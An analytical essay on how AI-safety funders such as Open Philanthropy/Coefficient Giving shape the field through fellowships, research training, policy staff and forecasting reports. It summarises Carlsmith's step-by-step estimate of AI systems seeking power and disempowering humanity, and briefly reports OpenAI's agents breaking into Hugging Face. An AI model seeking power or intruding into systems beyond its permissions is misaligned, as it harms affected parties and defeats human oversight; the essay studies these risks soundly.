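Horizon grew out of Open Philanthropy's Technology Policy Fellowship, which offered training, help finding a host, and a salary for six or twelve months, with a possible second term. Open Philanthropy supported 15 people in the first class, which started in 2022 and worked on AI or biosecurity. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reports that it set aside nearly $3 million for this class, or just under $200,000 per fellow. Open Philanthropy's spokesman told Politico that Horizon started the fellowship as a consultant and later became a separate legal entity, and that Open Philanthropy took no active part in screening, training or placing the fellows.

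The cost per person has stayed near that level. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career in Federal* (2026) lists a base salary of $130,000 for a mid-level fellow, $17,000 towards benefits, $3,000 for professional development and up to $3,000 for moving to Washington. The first year therefore costs up to $153,000, excluding Horizon's own staff costs. Past hosts include the Commerce and State Departments, the defence research agency DARPA and the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party.

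Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles tax filings, counts $30.1 million in grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024. Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, gave $11.8 million of it. Another $14 million came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which both manage donor-advised funds. The filings don't name the donors who recommended these grants, so the public cannot tell who gave almost half of the money.

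Horizon selects and trains the fellows, and the host supervises them and decides what they work on. In Congress, fellows can do almost anything a regular aide does. TechCongress, an older programme, tells applicants that they may write legislation, prepare hearings and investigations, and build coalitions with outside groups. Its panel scores applications without seeing names. TechCongress' *Selection Timeline* lists two interviews after that, one of 20 minutes and one of 45. The programme placed 15 fellows in January 2026. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists AI, cybersecurity, data privacy, export controls and energy among the subjects they advise on.

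TechCongress offers mid-career fellows $96,720 (*Apply to Our Fellowship Programs*), about half of what Horizon pays its most senior people. Horizon can therefore recruit people whose salaries a TechCongress stipend could not match, but it gets fewer fellows for the same money.

Most Horizon fellows seem to stay in policy. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a page for donors, says everyone who had finished the fellowship by then had remained in policy or public service. A later Horizon advertisement on the jobs site Rise puts the share at more than 90%. These categories are broad, so a fellow who leaves a Senate committee for a think tank that Coefficient funds counts as retained, even though the Senate has lost its adviser. People who apply for a policy fellowship already want to work in policy, so many of them might have ended up there anyway.

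### Training researchers

MATS pairs fellows with mentors from AI companies, government institutes and independent research groups. In summer 2026, it gave each fellow a $15,000 stipend, a $12,000 computing budget, housing, meals and a research manager. It counted 446 fellows over the previous four years. It has since moved to three programmes a year, and in the autumn it added tracks for founders and biosecurity. If each programme takes about 120 people, MATS will train as many in the next 15 months as it did in those four years.

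MATS reports that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security and around 10% have co-founded start-ups in the field. Its surveys offer weaker support than these numbers suggest. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reports that 72 alumni of the first four programmes replied to a 2024 survey, 46% of those asked. Of these, 78% were doing alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. That is 56 of the roughly 157 alumni asked, so the true share could be anywhere from 36%, if no non-respondents were doing such research, to 90%, if all of them were.

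Another 123 alumni answered a survey in the third quarter of 2025. MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to reply and treats the results as an upper bound on the programme's impact. Thirty-two respondents said MATS had improved their skills, 30 said it had strengthened their résumés, 24 mentioned professional connections and 21 mentioned a reference from their mentor. Better skills add to the research the field can do, but a stronger résumé may only help a MATS fellow get a job that would otherwise have gone to another good applicant.

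None of these figures comes with a comparison group, so it is impossible to tell how much MATS helped its fellows and how much it selected people who would have done well anyway. A comparison should be fairly easy to make, because mentors rank their applicants and put the lower-ranked ones on a waiting list. MATS could follow the people who just missed an offer and see where they work two years later.

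Suppose 80% of the 120 MATS fellows later work in AI safety, and so do 60% of the applicants who narrowly missed a place. MATS would then have added 24 safety researchers, not 96. Stipends and computing budgets for the 120 fellows total $3.24 million, so each additional researcher would cost $135,000, rather than the $34,000 we get by counting all 96. Both figures exclude housing and staff. The 60% is invented, and MATS may also help people who would have entered the field anyway to do so sooner or with better ideas. But a funder that relies on the 80% alone assumes that none of those 96 people would have worked in AI safety without MATS.

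### Who would otherwise have had the job

When a funder places someone in a job, somebody else usually does not get it. To estimate the value of the placement, the funder should therefore start with the difference between what this person achieves in the job and what the runner-up would have achieved there. The funder should subtract the value of the work the person gave up and add the value of whatever the runner-up does instead.

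Suppose a Senate office is looking for a technology adviser. On an invented scale, the funder's candidate would do 100 points of good a year in the job, and the runner-up would do 70. If the candidate is hired, she gives up a research post where she does 20 points of good a year, and the runner-up joins a company and does 5 there. The placement therefore adds only 15 points a year (100 − 70 − 20 + 5).

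| Situation | Calculation | Value of the placement |
|---|---|---|
| The office would have hired the runner-up | 100 − 70 − 20 + 5 | 15 |
| The runner-up is nearly as good | 100 − 90 − 20 + 5 | −5 |
| The candidate's old employer finds a successor who does 15 of the 20 points | 100 − 70 − 5 + 5 | 30 |
| The office had no money to hire anyone | 100 − 20 | 80 |

The last row is the best argument for privately paid fellowships. If an office has no budget for an AI adviser, a free one does not displace anybody. But the office might have taken a TechCongress fellow instead, and then one of the first three rows applies. Horizon's co-founder Remco Zwetsloot told Politico that government offices should ideally employ their own permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists do not overpower them. He said he hopes programmes like his will become unnecessary.

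Whether training another researcher adds to the field depends on what limits hiring. Berger and Oehlsen describe a severe shortage of talent in AI safety. If a research group has money for ten people and can find only seven good ones, an eighth does not push anybody out. If 50 good people are already competing for the ten places, another trained applicant adds little, and the funder should probably pay for more places. MATS turns away about 2,000 applicants each time, so there is plenty of interest, but it is unclear from that figure how many of them a research group would want to hire.

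### Jobs at AI companies

Coefficient's leaders say their fellowships should help people build careers at AI companies, nonprofits and government offices. MATS says over 200 of its alumni work at organisations such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and RAND, a think tank. Because this is a single total, a donor can't tell from it how many went to the companies.

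The case for sending safety-minded people to AI companies is that staff there decide how long to test a new model and whether to release it, often before outsiders know the model exists. Even an excellent safety technique has no effect until a developer uses it, and a colleague who understands the technique can get it adopted sooner than an outsider who has written a paper about it. Placements also cost the funder little, because the company pays the salary and the funder pays only for training.

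A rich company will usually fill a safety post with somebody competent even without a philanthropy's help, so most of the time the placement may be worth little more than in the table's first two rows. It could be worth far more in the rare case where the person refuses to approve a dangerous release that the runner-up would have approved.

The first argument against placing people at AI companies is that it can speed up AI development. Safety work can make a model easier to sell, and people change jobs once they are inside a company. MATS's 2024 alumni report lists two people who worked on pretraining at Anthropic. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model and gives it most of its abilities. The two are a small part of the total, and one also worked on alignment, but a funder that opposes faster progress would have helped to train both.

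Staff may also have less influence than the argument assumes. In 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned and wrote that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety. OpenAI then dissolved the team. If one of the team's leaders could not get what he thought the work required, a new graduate of a training programme probably cannot either.

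People who own shares in their employer have a financial reason to see its risks as acceptable. Funders can develop a similar bias. A commenter in the forum thread *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA* questions funders' strategy of working inside companies and cites Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development. Elmore says that many institutions in the effective altruism community will not fund such campaigns because they could lose influence by doing so. If she is right, funders' wish to stay on good terms with developers affects which campaigns they support.

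Each side's case is stronger for some jobs than for others. Somebody with authority over testing or release could change what a company does, and so could somebody willing to warn the public. A researcher who makes a commercial model more reliable mostly does what the company would have paid someone else to do. 80,000 Hours notes that hundreds of people at Anthropic and OpenAI are already concerned about AI safety. One more ordinary researcher is unlikely to bring either company a new view. A funder that wants to place people at these companies should probably train them for particular roles, and should ask graduates what decisions they have changed as well as where they work.

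### Schmidt's money in the White House science office

Placements in government have caused more public controversy than placements in companies. In March 2022 Politico reported that Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic company of Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, had indirectly paid staff in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The office advises the president on science and was then working on AI policy.

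The best-known case was that of Marc Aidinoff, a former adviser to Joe Biden. In a letter to the office's director, the Republican senator Grassley (2023) cites an internal email from August 2021, in which an official wrote that the Energy Department had "secured Schmidt Futures as a funding source" for Aidinoff. He joined the office as a fellow of the Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit. Six weeks later the privately funded fellowship ended and he became acting chief of staff, one of the most senior jobs in the office.

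The money went through the federation, a charity, because US law did not let Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic limited liability company, pay for such posts directly. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets federal agencies borrow people from universities, nonprofits and some other organisations, which may continue to pay them. By December 2022, according to the reports Grassley cites, Schmidt had helped to fund the salaries of more than two dozen officials in this way.

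Critics objected that Schmidt owned shares in companies the office's work could affect. Grassley names Google, the military AI contractor Rebellion Defense and two other AI companies. In *Playing Both Sides*, written for the privacy group EPIC, Winters (2022) argues that the arrangement increased Schmidt's already considerable influence over federal AI policy. The Daily Beast's *Whistleblower Alleges Former Google CEO Has Unprecedented Sway Over White House Science* reports that a whistleblower had raised concerns and that watchdogs considered the payments potentially unethical.

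Schmidt Futures was one of more than 20 backers of the federation's programme, so it did not pay every fellow's salary alone. But some White House officials treated the federation and Schmidt Futures as interchangeable, and pooling money does little to separate a donor from a fellow if the fellow's boss knows whose money it is. None of this shows that Aidinoff or anybody else changed a policy to suit Schmidt.

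### Horizon fellows in Congress

Politico reported in October 2023 that the three senators helping Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer prepare AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license advanced AI, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Defense, Homeland Security and State Departments and on two important committees.

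Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that people funded by Open Philanthropy would draw lawmakers' attention to extinction and away from bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. She also thought licensing would protect the biggest developers from competition. Open Philanthropy had given money to OpenAI, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, replied that rules for the most powerful models would burden those companies and spare smaller ones. Politico reports that many experts disagree.

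Zwetsloot said the fellowship did not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for their views on long-term risk, or steer fellows to particular offices. But Politico found an August 2022 Open Philanthropy document saying the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks. It also said the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Horizon's later description leaves out the line about shared interests.

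This dispute matters to the funder as well as its critics. If Horizon's fellows think about AI much as other technologists do, Coefficient is paying for better-informed government in general, and the fellows' skill has to justify the expense. If they mostly share Coefficient's fears about AI, they may do more for its goals, but the critics are then right to call the programme a channel of influence.

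Open Philanthropy had published the names of the first fellows, and Horizon listed later ones on its website, so Fortune (2023) went too far when it summarised the Politico article and called this influence covert. David Skaggs, a former congressman who long chaired the board of the House's ethics office, complained more narrowly that the separate organisation disguised where the money came from, and he wanted full disclosure. His objection is harder to answer, because Zwetsloot would not say how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy.

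Politico also did not show that a fellow had changed a bill. Senator Todd Young's office said its fellow had little to do with AI policy, and Senator Martin Heinrich's office said senior aides always supervised theirs. Offices have a reason to play down such help, but they also know better than outsiders what the fellows contributed.

Horizon continued to grow and placed people with both parties. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones by November 2025. One Republican host, Senator Jim Banks, had introduced a bill that would give American customers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. His office did not say whether its fellow had worked on the bill. A source close to Horizon told the newspaper that some fellows were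 sceptical of export controls and effective altruism, and some had published essays against heavy regulation of AI.

### The rules for borrowed staff

When an agency borrows somebody under the 1970 act, federal guidance requires a written agreement covering the purpose of the assignment, what each side gains, who supervises and pays the person, and how conflict-of-interest laws apply. Politico and the Washington Examiner write that the act also covers fellows in Congress, but Grassley's letter describes it as a programme for federal agencies. The House and Senate have their own ethics rules for fellows with outside funding.

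Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, proposed a stricter rule for Congress, under which fellows would not work on any issue in which their funder has a specific policy interest. The rule would work for a farming fellowship whose donor also cares about chip exports. But it would keep Horizon's AI experts from working on AI, leaving congressional offices no reason to host them. Skaggs's demand for disclosure would be much less disruptive and would let voters and reporters judge each case.

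Private money does not always pay the salaries of people on loan to the government. Ben Buchanan, who helped design Biden's limits on chip exports to China, came to the White House from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Open Philanthropy funded almost entirely. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) found that Georgetown continued to pay him and that the government reimbursed it every month. Open Philanthropy therefore did not pay for his government work, and a ban on privately funded salaries would not have affected its funding of the center where he built his expertise. Buchanan told the Examiner that he had followed all ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff.

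Senator Ted Cruz took up the issue in July 2024 and asked four agencies which AI staff they had borrowed. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin* states that agencies still did not have to report such assignments to the government's central personnel office, 18 months after Grassley's letter. Critics who disagree about AI policy can still agree on disclosure. Cruz complained that Schmidt's associates had pushed the White House to worry about discrimination by algorithms. Raji had nearly the opposite complaint about Horizon, that its fellows would make Congress forget such discrimination.

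In 2025 Moskovitz voluntarily moved his Anthropic shares, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. He no longer profits personally from policies that help Anthropic, but his charity still gains when the shares rise.

The government has been borrowing more people. A White House task force recommended in April 2024 that agencies consider expanding such exchanges, and Buchanan says Donald Trump's administration has also used the 1970 act to hire AI experts. Government Executive (2026) describes a separate programme, the US Tech Force, under which companies such as Oracle, Meta and Palantir in effect lend employees to the government temporarily and guarantee them their old jobs back. These employees are tied more directly to a technology company than most Horizon fellows are, because they know which company they will return to.

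## Doing research and policy work in-house

A funder that wants a particular question answered, or a particular case put to officials, can give the job to its own staff. A fellowship programme, by contrast, has little say over what a fellow tells the senator she works for.

Before choosing a strategy, a funder has to decide how much to spend on AI rather than malaria, and how fast. That depends on when very capable AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. In 2016 Open Philanthropy estimated that transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, had at least a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. Berger and Oehlsen recall that the estimate felt very bold. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder who then ran Open Philanthropy, wrote at the time that AI would probably have been a focus area even without this belief, but that he needed it to justify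 giving AI such a high priority.

Staff can also use what people tell a funder in confidence, such as a lab's unpublished results, but outsiders then cannot check the reasoning. A commenter on Yudkowsky (2025), *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, recalls a private talk in 2018, hosted by about two people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy. The hosts took seriously the possibility that powerful AI would come soon, but insisted on secrecy because they feared others would conclude that AI was important to get involved in, rather than that it was risky.

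People also read a large funder's work because of who published it. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a review of one Open Philanthropy report, points out that Open Philanthropy had $20 billion, probably most of the money in the field, so its decisions mattered a lot.

### Three reports from Open Philanthropy

Ajeya Cotra, a senior researcher, wrote that report after Open Philanthropy asked her in 2020 to work out when human-level AI would arrive. Training GPT-3, the most advanced AI model at the time, took about 10²³ arithmetic operations. Cotra estimated how many operations it would take to train a transformative model, and then the year somebody could afford that many.

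For the first estimate she used comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. For one anchor, she started from the computing power of a human brain and considered how far ahead the AI would have to plan, from seconds to years. For another, she counted all the computation in animal brains over evolution, around 10⁴⁵ operations. She spread 90% of her probability over the anchors and, as Epoch AI explains, kept 10% for the chance that they were all far too low. For the second estimate she projected spending on AI, the price of computing, and improvements in algorithms, which let developers get the same result with fewer operations. Her median date was around 2050.

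In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra (2020) asked readers not to share the main graphs widely, partly because the conclusions were not yet Open Philanthropy's "institutional view". Karnofsky nevertheless explained the report to a general audience on his blog, Cold Takes, and many people took it as Open Philanthropy's position.

Cotra's method has held up better than the date it produced. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, she was right that computing power would drive progress and came close on how much companies would spend. But she expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, and they improved by about 200%. She had warned that she spent less time on this estimate than on any other main part of the model, and she relied mainly on one paper about image recognition. She expected effective computing power to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold.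 A trillion-fold increase takes about 22 years at the rate she expected and less than 12 at the actual rate.

By 2022 Cotra had moved her own median to 2040. A better figure for algorithms might not have made the forecast more accurate, because the model has so many uncertain inputs that its author could adjust another one until the date looked respectable. An author who works for a large funder may feel more pressure than most to do this.

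Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher on Open Philanthropy's staff, asked in 2021 how likely it was that AI systems would seize power from humans by 2070. He broke the event into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans and acts strategically, at an acceptable price | 65% | 65% |
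| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| They go on to disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This permanently ruins humanity's prospects | 95% | 5.1% |

His overall estimate was therefore about 5%. Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to review the draft, and their estimates ranged from far below 1% to more than 77%. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), accuses Carlsmith of the "Multiple Stage Fallacy", arguing that anyone who splits an event into enough steps and gives each a moderate probability will get a small number whatever the truth. Raising the two 40% figures to 60% increases the result from about 5% to about 12%. In 2022 Carlsmith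 raised his estimate to over 10%. The forecast is about 2070, so nobody can score it yet. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but they caused far less than $1 trillion in damage.

In a 2023 report, Tom Davidson estimated how long it would take to get from AI that could do a fifth of the world's intellectual work to AI that could do all of it. He built a model of the economy in which AI gradually takes over research tasks, including research on chips and algorithms, so that each advance speeds up the next. His median estimate was about three years, with roughly a one in four chance that it would take less than one.

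Adding this feedback to Cotra's approach moved the median date for human-level AI from 2053 to 2043. But Davidson had kept Cotra's slow estimate of how fast algorithms improve. John Crox later put measured growth rates into the model and got 2030. It is still unclear whether the transition itself will take three years.

Davidson's report came out two months after ChatGPT. An engineer who worked on the report's model says in Yudkowsky's thread that the basic argument existed by December 2021 and that Davidson spent the next year on feedback and robustness checks. That is a long time to check a warning about rapid change, but it explains the timing without supposing that Open Philanthropy held the report back until short forecasts were respectable.

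### Whether the reports decided the grants

Yudkowsky believes that Open Philanthropy allocated its money based on a mistaken view that AI was 30 years off and the chance of ruin was below 10%. He recalls staff telling him in person that Cotra's and Carlsmith's work represented Open Philanthropy's outlook and that MIRI should expect it to affect decisions about MIRI's funding.

A researcher who used to work at one of Open Philanthropy's grantees agrees that "30 years and 10%" fairly summarised the organisation's beliefs around 2020. He doubts that these beliefs changed many technical grants, because a funder can do more if AI arrives soon. Suppose AI has a 20% chance of arriving within 15 years, and a grant aimed at early arrival would do 10 units of good if that happened. A grant aimed at later arrival would do only 2 units if that happened instead, since others would have time to help.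 The first grant is worth 2 units on average (0.2 × 10) and the second 1.6 (0.8 × 2), so even a funder that considers early arrival unlikely should plan for it.

The executive who oversaw Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022 says he planned by regularly asking what the organisation should do if it had ten, five or three years left. He considered a 10–50% chance by 2036 reason enough to act urgently, and now puts the chance at over 50% by about 2031.

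This is a good defence of how the funder chose among AI projects, but a weaker one of how much it spent on AI overall, since AI had to compete for money with work on malaria and farm animals. Cari Tuna told Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* that for years she did not fully share her colleagues' urgency about AI. She changed her mind as evidence of progress accumulated and because she trusted the staff closest to it, rather than because of any single argument. If the donor needed to see that progress first, an earlier and more alarming forecast from Cotra might not have led to much more funding.

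### What the law allows

What staff may do to persuade lawmakers of their conclusions depends on who employs them. US tax law defines lobbying narrowly. A funder lobbies directly when it gives legislators or their staff its view on specific legislation. It lobbies indirectly when it gives the public such a view and urges people to act on it, for example by calling their senator. Trying to change an agency's regulations does not count as lobbying.

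A private foundation pays a 20% tax on any money it spends on lobbying. A manager who knowingly approved the spending owes 5%, up to $10,000. If the foundation doesn't correct the mistake, which includes recovering the money where possible, it owes another 100%. A $100,000 lobbying campaign could cost a foundation an additional $120,000 in tax.

The exceptions allow a lot of research. A foundation may publish a study that takes a side on a bill if it sets out the facts fully enough for readers to judge for themselves, distributes the study broadly and doesn't urge readers to contact legislators. It may also give technical advice when a committee asks in writing, discuss broad social problems, and defend its own legal powers and tax status. It may give general support to a charity that lobbies if it doesn't earmark the money for lobbying.

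Berger and Oehlsen name California's SB 53, a bill on safety practices at large AI developers, among the proposals they find valuable. A private foundation could probably publish that remark on its website without owing tax, because it contains no call to action. If a foundation employee emailed the same sentence to a California legislator before the vote, the email would be lobbying.

A public charity may lobby as long as this is not a substantial part of its work. Because "substantial" has no exact definition, most charities can choose a numerical limit instead: 20% of the first $500,000 they spend on their mission, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000, and 5% of the rest, with the total capped at $1 million. A charity that spends $10 million a year could spend $650,000 on lobbying, with no more than a quarter of that going to appeals to the public. The limit reaches its cap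 at $17 million of spending, so a charity that spends $100 million can devote only 1% of its budget to lobbying.

A 501(c)(4) group has no such limit, and neither does a limited liability company.

| Action | Private foundation | Public charity | 501(c)(4) group | Limited liability company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a balanced study of AI licensing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ask a senator to vote for a licensing bill | Taxed | Within its limit | Yes | Yes |
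| Ask the Commerce Department to change a chip export rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pay for independent adverts supporting a candidate | No | No | If elections are not its main activity | Yes |

Campaigns often need more than one of these forms. Bridgespan's *Using All the Tools in the Toolkit* describes a campaign for more public spending on early childhood education. A charity and its allies organised for years, but legislators blocked the ballot measure until voters elected more sympathetic ones in 2020. The director of the charity's 501(c)(4) sister group said neither kind of organisation could have won alone.

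A separate federal disclosure law applies to all four forms. An organisation must register if its quarterly lobbying costs pass a small threshold and it has an employee who both contacts officials more than once and spends at least a fifth of their working time on lobbying. Unlike tax law, the disclosure law also covers contacts about regulations.

### Coefficient's policy team

Open Philanthropy became a limited liability company in 2017. Karnofsky (2017) explained in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization* that as a private foundation, its running costs would have been tax-deductible, but its staff would have been more restricted in how they could spend their time on opportunities outside ordinary charities. He could imagine, for example, recommending support for district attorney candidates.

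According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*, researchers typically work for a separate nonprofit, while the company employs the people who investigate and recommend grants. The grants come from several bodies, including a 501(c)(4) called the Action Fund. InfluenceWatch's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund*, a critical profile that draws on tax filings, puts the fund's 2023 spending at $77.5 million. That total covers all the fund's causes, not just lobbying, but under the numerical limit no public charity, whatever its size, could have spent more than $1 million on lobbying that year. Good Ventures, a foundation, could not avoid the tax on foundation lobbying by paying the company to lobby.

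Open Philanthropy's AI policy staff grew quickly after 2024. In early 2025 the organization advertised for an adviser in Washington who would meet officials, build coalitions and direct $10 million to $30 million in the first year. It did not expect the adviser to need to register as a lobbyist. In March 2025 it hired a head of government relations who had been chief of staff to Senator Kyrsten Sinema (Coefficient Giving's staff biography *Michael Brownlie*). A year later it recruited an adviser from the office of Congressman Ted Lieu, where he had worked on the bipartisan House task force on AI (Coefficient Giving's *Zachary Atran*).

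In July 2026 Caleb Watney became Coefficient Giving's first managing director of public policy. He is in charge of US AI policy, government relations and a fund for economic growth, according to *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026). Muehlhauser, who had run all AI governance work, including US policy, helped recruit him and now concentrates on other countries and on governance more broadly. Watney wants well-vetted ideas and thoughtful people to be available when lawmakers need them.

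Most of this work is still grantmaking. Coefficient Giving's job listing *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy* offers $189,000 to $280,000 a year for people who will each allocate tens of millions of dollars, find founders and build coalitions that survive a change of government. A grantmaker who meets congressional staff every week can see which questions nobody has answered and pay a think tank to answer them. The think tank then publishes the work under its own name, and it usually has more specialists than the funder.

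Watney came from such a think tank, the Institute for Progress, which he co-founded and which Coefficient funded from early on. While hiring him, Coefficient praised the institute's "incredible track record of counterfactual policy impact", but this is a funder's opinion of its own grantee. Watney now oversees a budget that could support his former colleagues.

A funder's name can also count against it. In February 2026, Fox News' *Philanthropy group ripped for bankrolling 'radical' defund the police, anti-ICE groups* attacked Coefficient for its past criminal justice grants. Coefficient replied that the projects were meant to improve public safety, cut government spending and keep families together, and that it stopped making such grants in 2021. A Republican aide who has read the article may find it easier to meet with a think tank than with its funder.

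### Funders with other aims

Funders with quite different politics have made similar choices. In 2019, John Arnold, a former energy trader, and his wife Laura reorganised their giving around a limited liability company that could draw on a foundation of nearly $2 billion, a donor-advised fund and a 501(c)(4). The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *John and Laura Arnold Join Other Billionaires* (2019) reports that they wanted to rely more on political advocacy for causes such as cheaper health care.

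Omidyar Network, the philanthropic firm of eBay's founder Pierre Omidyar, worries more about the power of technology companies than about extinction. In 2020 it published two detailed legal arguments for antitrust cases, one against Google over its advertising business and one against Facebook. David Dinielli, an adviser at the firm, wrote them with the Yale economist Fiona Scott Morton. The US government later sued both companies. In April 2025 a judge ruled that Google had illegally monopolised parts of the online advertising market, and in November 2025 another judge ruled for Facebook's owner, Meta.

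Omidyar's papers may have changed little, because the government had its own lawyers and evidence. Judges heard both sides of each case before anything happened to the companies. When an AI funder privately persuades an official, its arguments are rarely tested in a similar way.

### Reich's argument about power

Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford, questions whether foundations should have this much influence in the first place. His book *Just Giving* (2018) gives roughly this argument:

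1. Citizens of a democracy should have a roughly equal say in public decisions.
2. A large foundation turns private wealth into power over those decisions, for example by choosing which policies get expert support.
3. Nobody can hold the foundation to account. It has no customers or voters to lose, and grantees who hope for more money have reason to keep quiet.
4. Other citizens help to pay, because the donor's tax break leaves the government with less revenue, but the donor alone chooses the purpose.
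5. A foundation can last for ever, so a dead donor's wishes can continue to direct the money.
6. This power therefore needs a justification beyond the donor's generosity.

Tuna accepts the facts behind the third premise and sees them as an advantage. She told Stanford PACS that governments must justify decisions to voters and businesses answer to shareholders, while philanthropy faces fewer such constraints. But she regrets how slowly Coefficient acted on lead poisoning, which it identified in 2019 as a possible cause to work on. Children exposed to lead in the meantime could not hold her accountable as voters or customers could.

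Reich does not want to abolish foundations, which he thinks can justify their existence by funding long experiments that other institutions avoid. Politicians want results before the next election and companies want a return, but a foundation can wait decades and tolerate failure. If an experiment works, the public can examine the results and decide through its elected government whether to adopt it.

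This defence fits Cotra's report well. She spent months on a strange question that few companies or agencies would have paid her to answer, and anyone could criticise her reasoning. The defence is weaker for a policy team, which tries to influence the decision that Reich wants to leave to the public. It is weaker still if the funder expects transformative AI within a few years, because that funder will want a law before the experiment has finished.

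Coefficient's legal form weakens some of Reich's premises and strengthens others. Its running costs get no charitable tax break, though most of the money it moves has gone through tax-exempt bodies. Tuna and Moskovitz also intend to spend their fortune rather than preserve it forever. But a limited liability company has to disclose very little, which the historian Stanley Katz, quoted in Inside Philanthropy's *What Exactly Is a Philanthropic LLC?*, calls one of the greatest flaws in the law on philanthropy. Coefficient voluntarily publishes many of its grants but could stop doing so.

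Coefficient could reply that AI companies lobby too, and that if safety funders withdrew, officials would mostly hear from the companies. This seems right, but it is a reason for funders to raise arguments the companies leave out, and a much stronger reason to do so in public, where the companies and everyone else can respond.

### Grantees who might not disagree

Even people who don't share Reich's worry about democracy may worry about the quality of the research. If the largest funder in a small field publishes an estimate, researchers who need its money have a reason not to publish a very different one.

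Berger and Oehlsen say that Open Philanthropy deliberately funded people who disagreed with it and with each other. They cite two groups of grantees that studied whether language models help people make biological weapons. One found that the models could help people with little laboratory training, and the other found no substantial increase in the risk of an attack.

Yudkowsky doesn't think tolerating disagreement proves much. He asks whether anyone who thought AI was coming sooner, or was more dangerous, ever controlled a substantial budget before ChatGPT. A commenter who knew the staff replies that many of them held such views and that most of the AI safety money went to projects aimed at those scenarios. If so, the published reports understated how worried the grantmakers were, and an applicant who tailored a proposal to Carlsmith's 5% estimate would have misjudged what the grantmakers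 believed.

The former grantee in the same thread remembers that somebody at Open Philanthropy refused to give him their opinion on a question because they did not want grantees to adapt their beliefs to the funder's. He found this frustrating and insisted that his group had strong opinions of its own. He also thinks that some communities deferred a great deal to Open Philanthropy, mostly because they considered its staff good thinkers. A funder can't keep its opinions from applicants once it has published them, and any applicant could look up Cotra's median after September 2020.

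## Bringing researchers, companies and governments together

Even if research persuades every AI company that longer testing is needed, nothing may change, because no company wants to be the only one to wait. Bringing the parties together can help when each would act if it expected the others to do the same.

### The assurance game

Suppose two developers, A and B, each have a new model and must choose between testing it for another month and releasing it now. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for a developer, counting its profits and its share of the danger from undertested models.

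| | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 10 for each | 0 for A, 7 for B |
| A releases | 7 for A, 0 for B | 4 for each |

A does better by waiting if B waits (10 against 7) and by releasing if B releases (4 against 0). Game theorists call this an assurance game because each player will cooperate once it is confident enough that the other will.

Let p be the probability A assigns to B waiting. On average, waiting is then worth 10p to A, and releasing is worth 7p + 4(1 − p), or 3p + 4. Waiting is better when 10p is more than 3p + 4, which means p is above 4/7, or about 57%. If A puts the chance at 40%, it will release, since waiting is worth 4 and releasing 5.2. If a meeting raises A's estimate to 70% without changing the payoffs, waiting is worth 7 and releasing 6.1, so A waits.

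The more companies there are, the more confident each must be that any other will wait. Suppose there are five, and a single early release does as much damage as B's did. A must now be 57% sure that all four others will wait. If it judges them separately, it has to be about 87% sure of each (0.87⁴ ≈ 0.57).

If the reward for releasing alone rises from 7 to 12, each company does better by releasing, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and talk alone does not help, because both companies would break any promise they made. A regulator could help by imposing a penalty of 3 points on any company that released early. Releasing alone would then be worth 9 and releasing together 1, which would make this an assurance game again, with a threshold of 50%.

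Even in an assurance game, a promise may be worth little. The economist Robert Aumann pointed out that some players want the other side to cooperate whatever they plan to do themselves. In the table, if A releases, it gets 7 if B waits but only 4 if B also releases, so A has reason to promise to wait even if it is lying. B should therefore give more weight to promises it can check, such as an offer to let outside inspectors see the testing.

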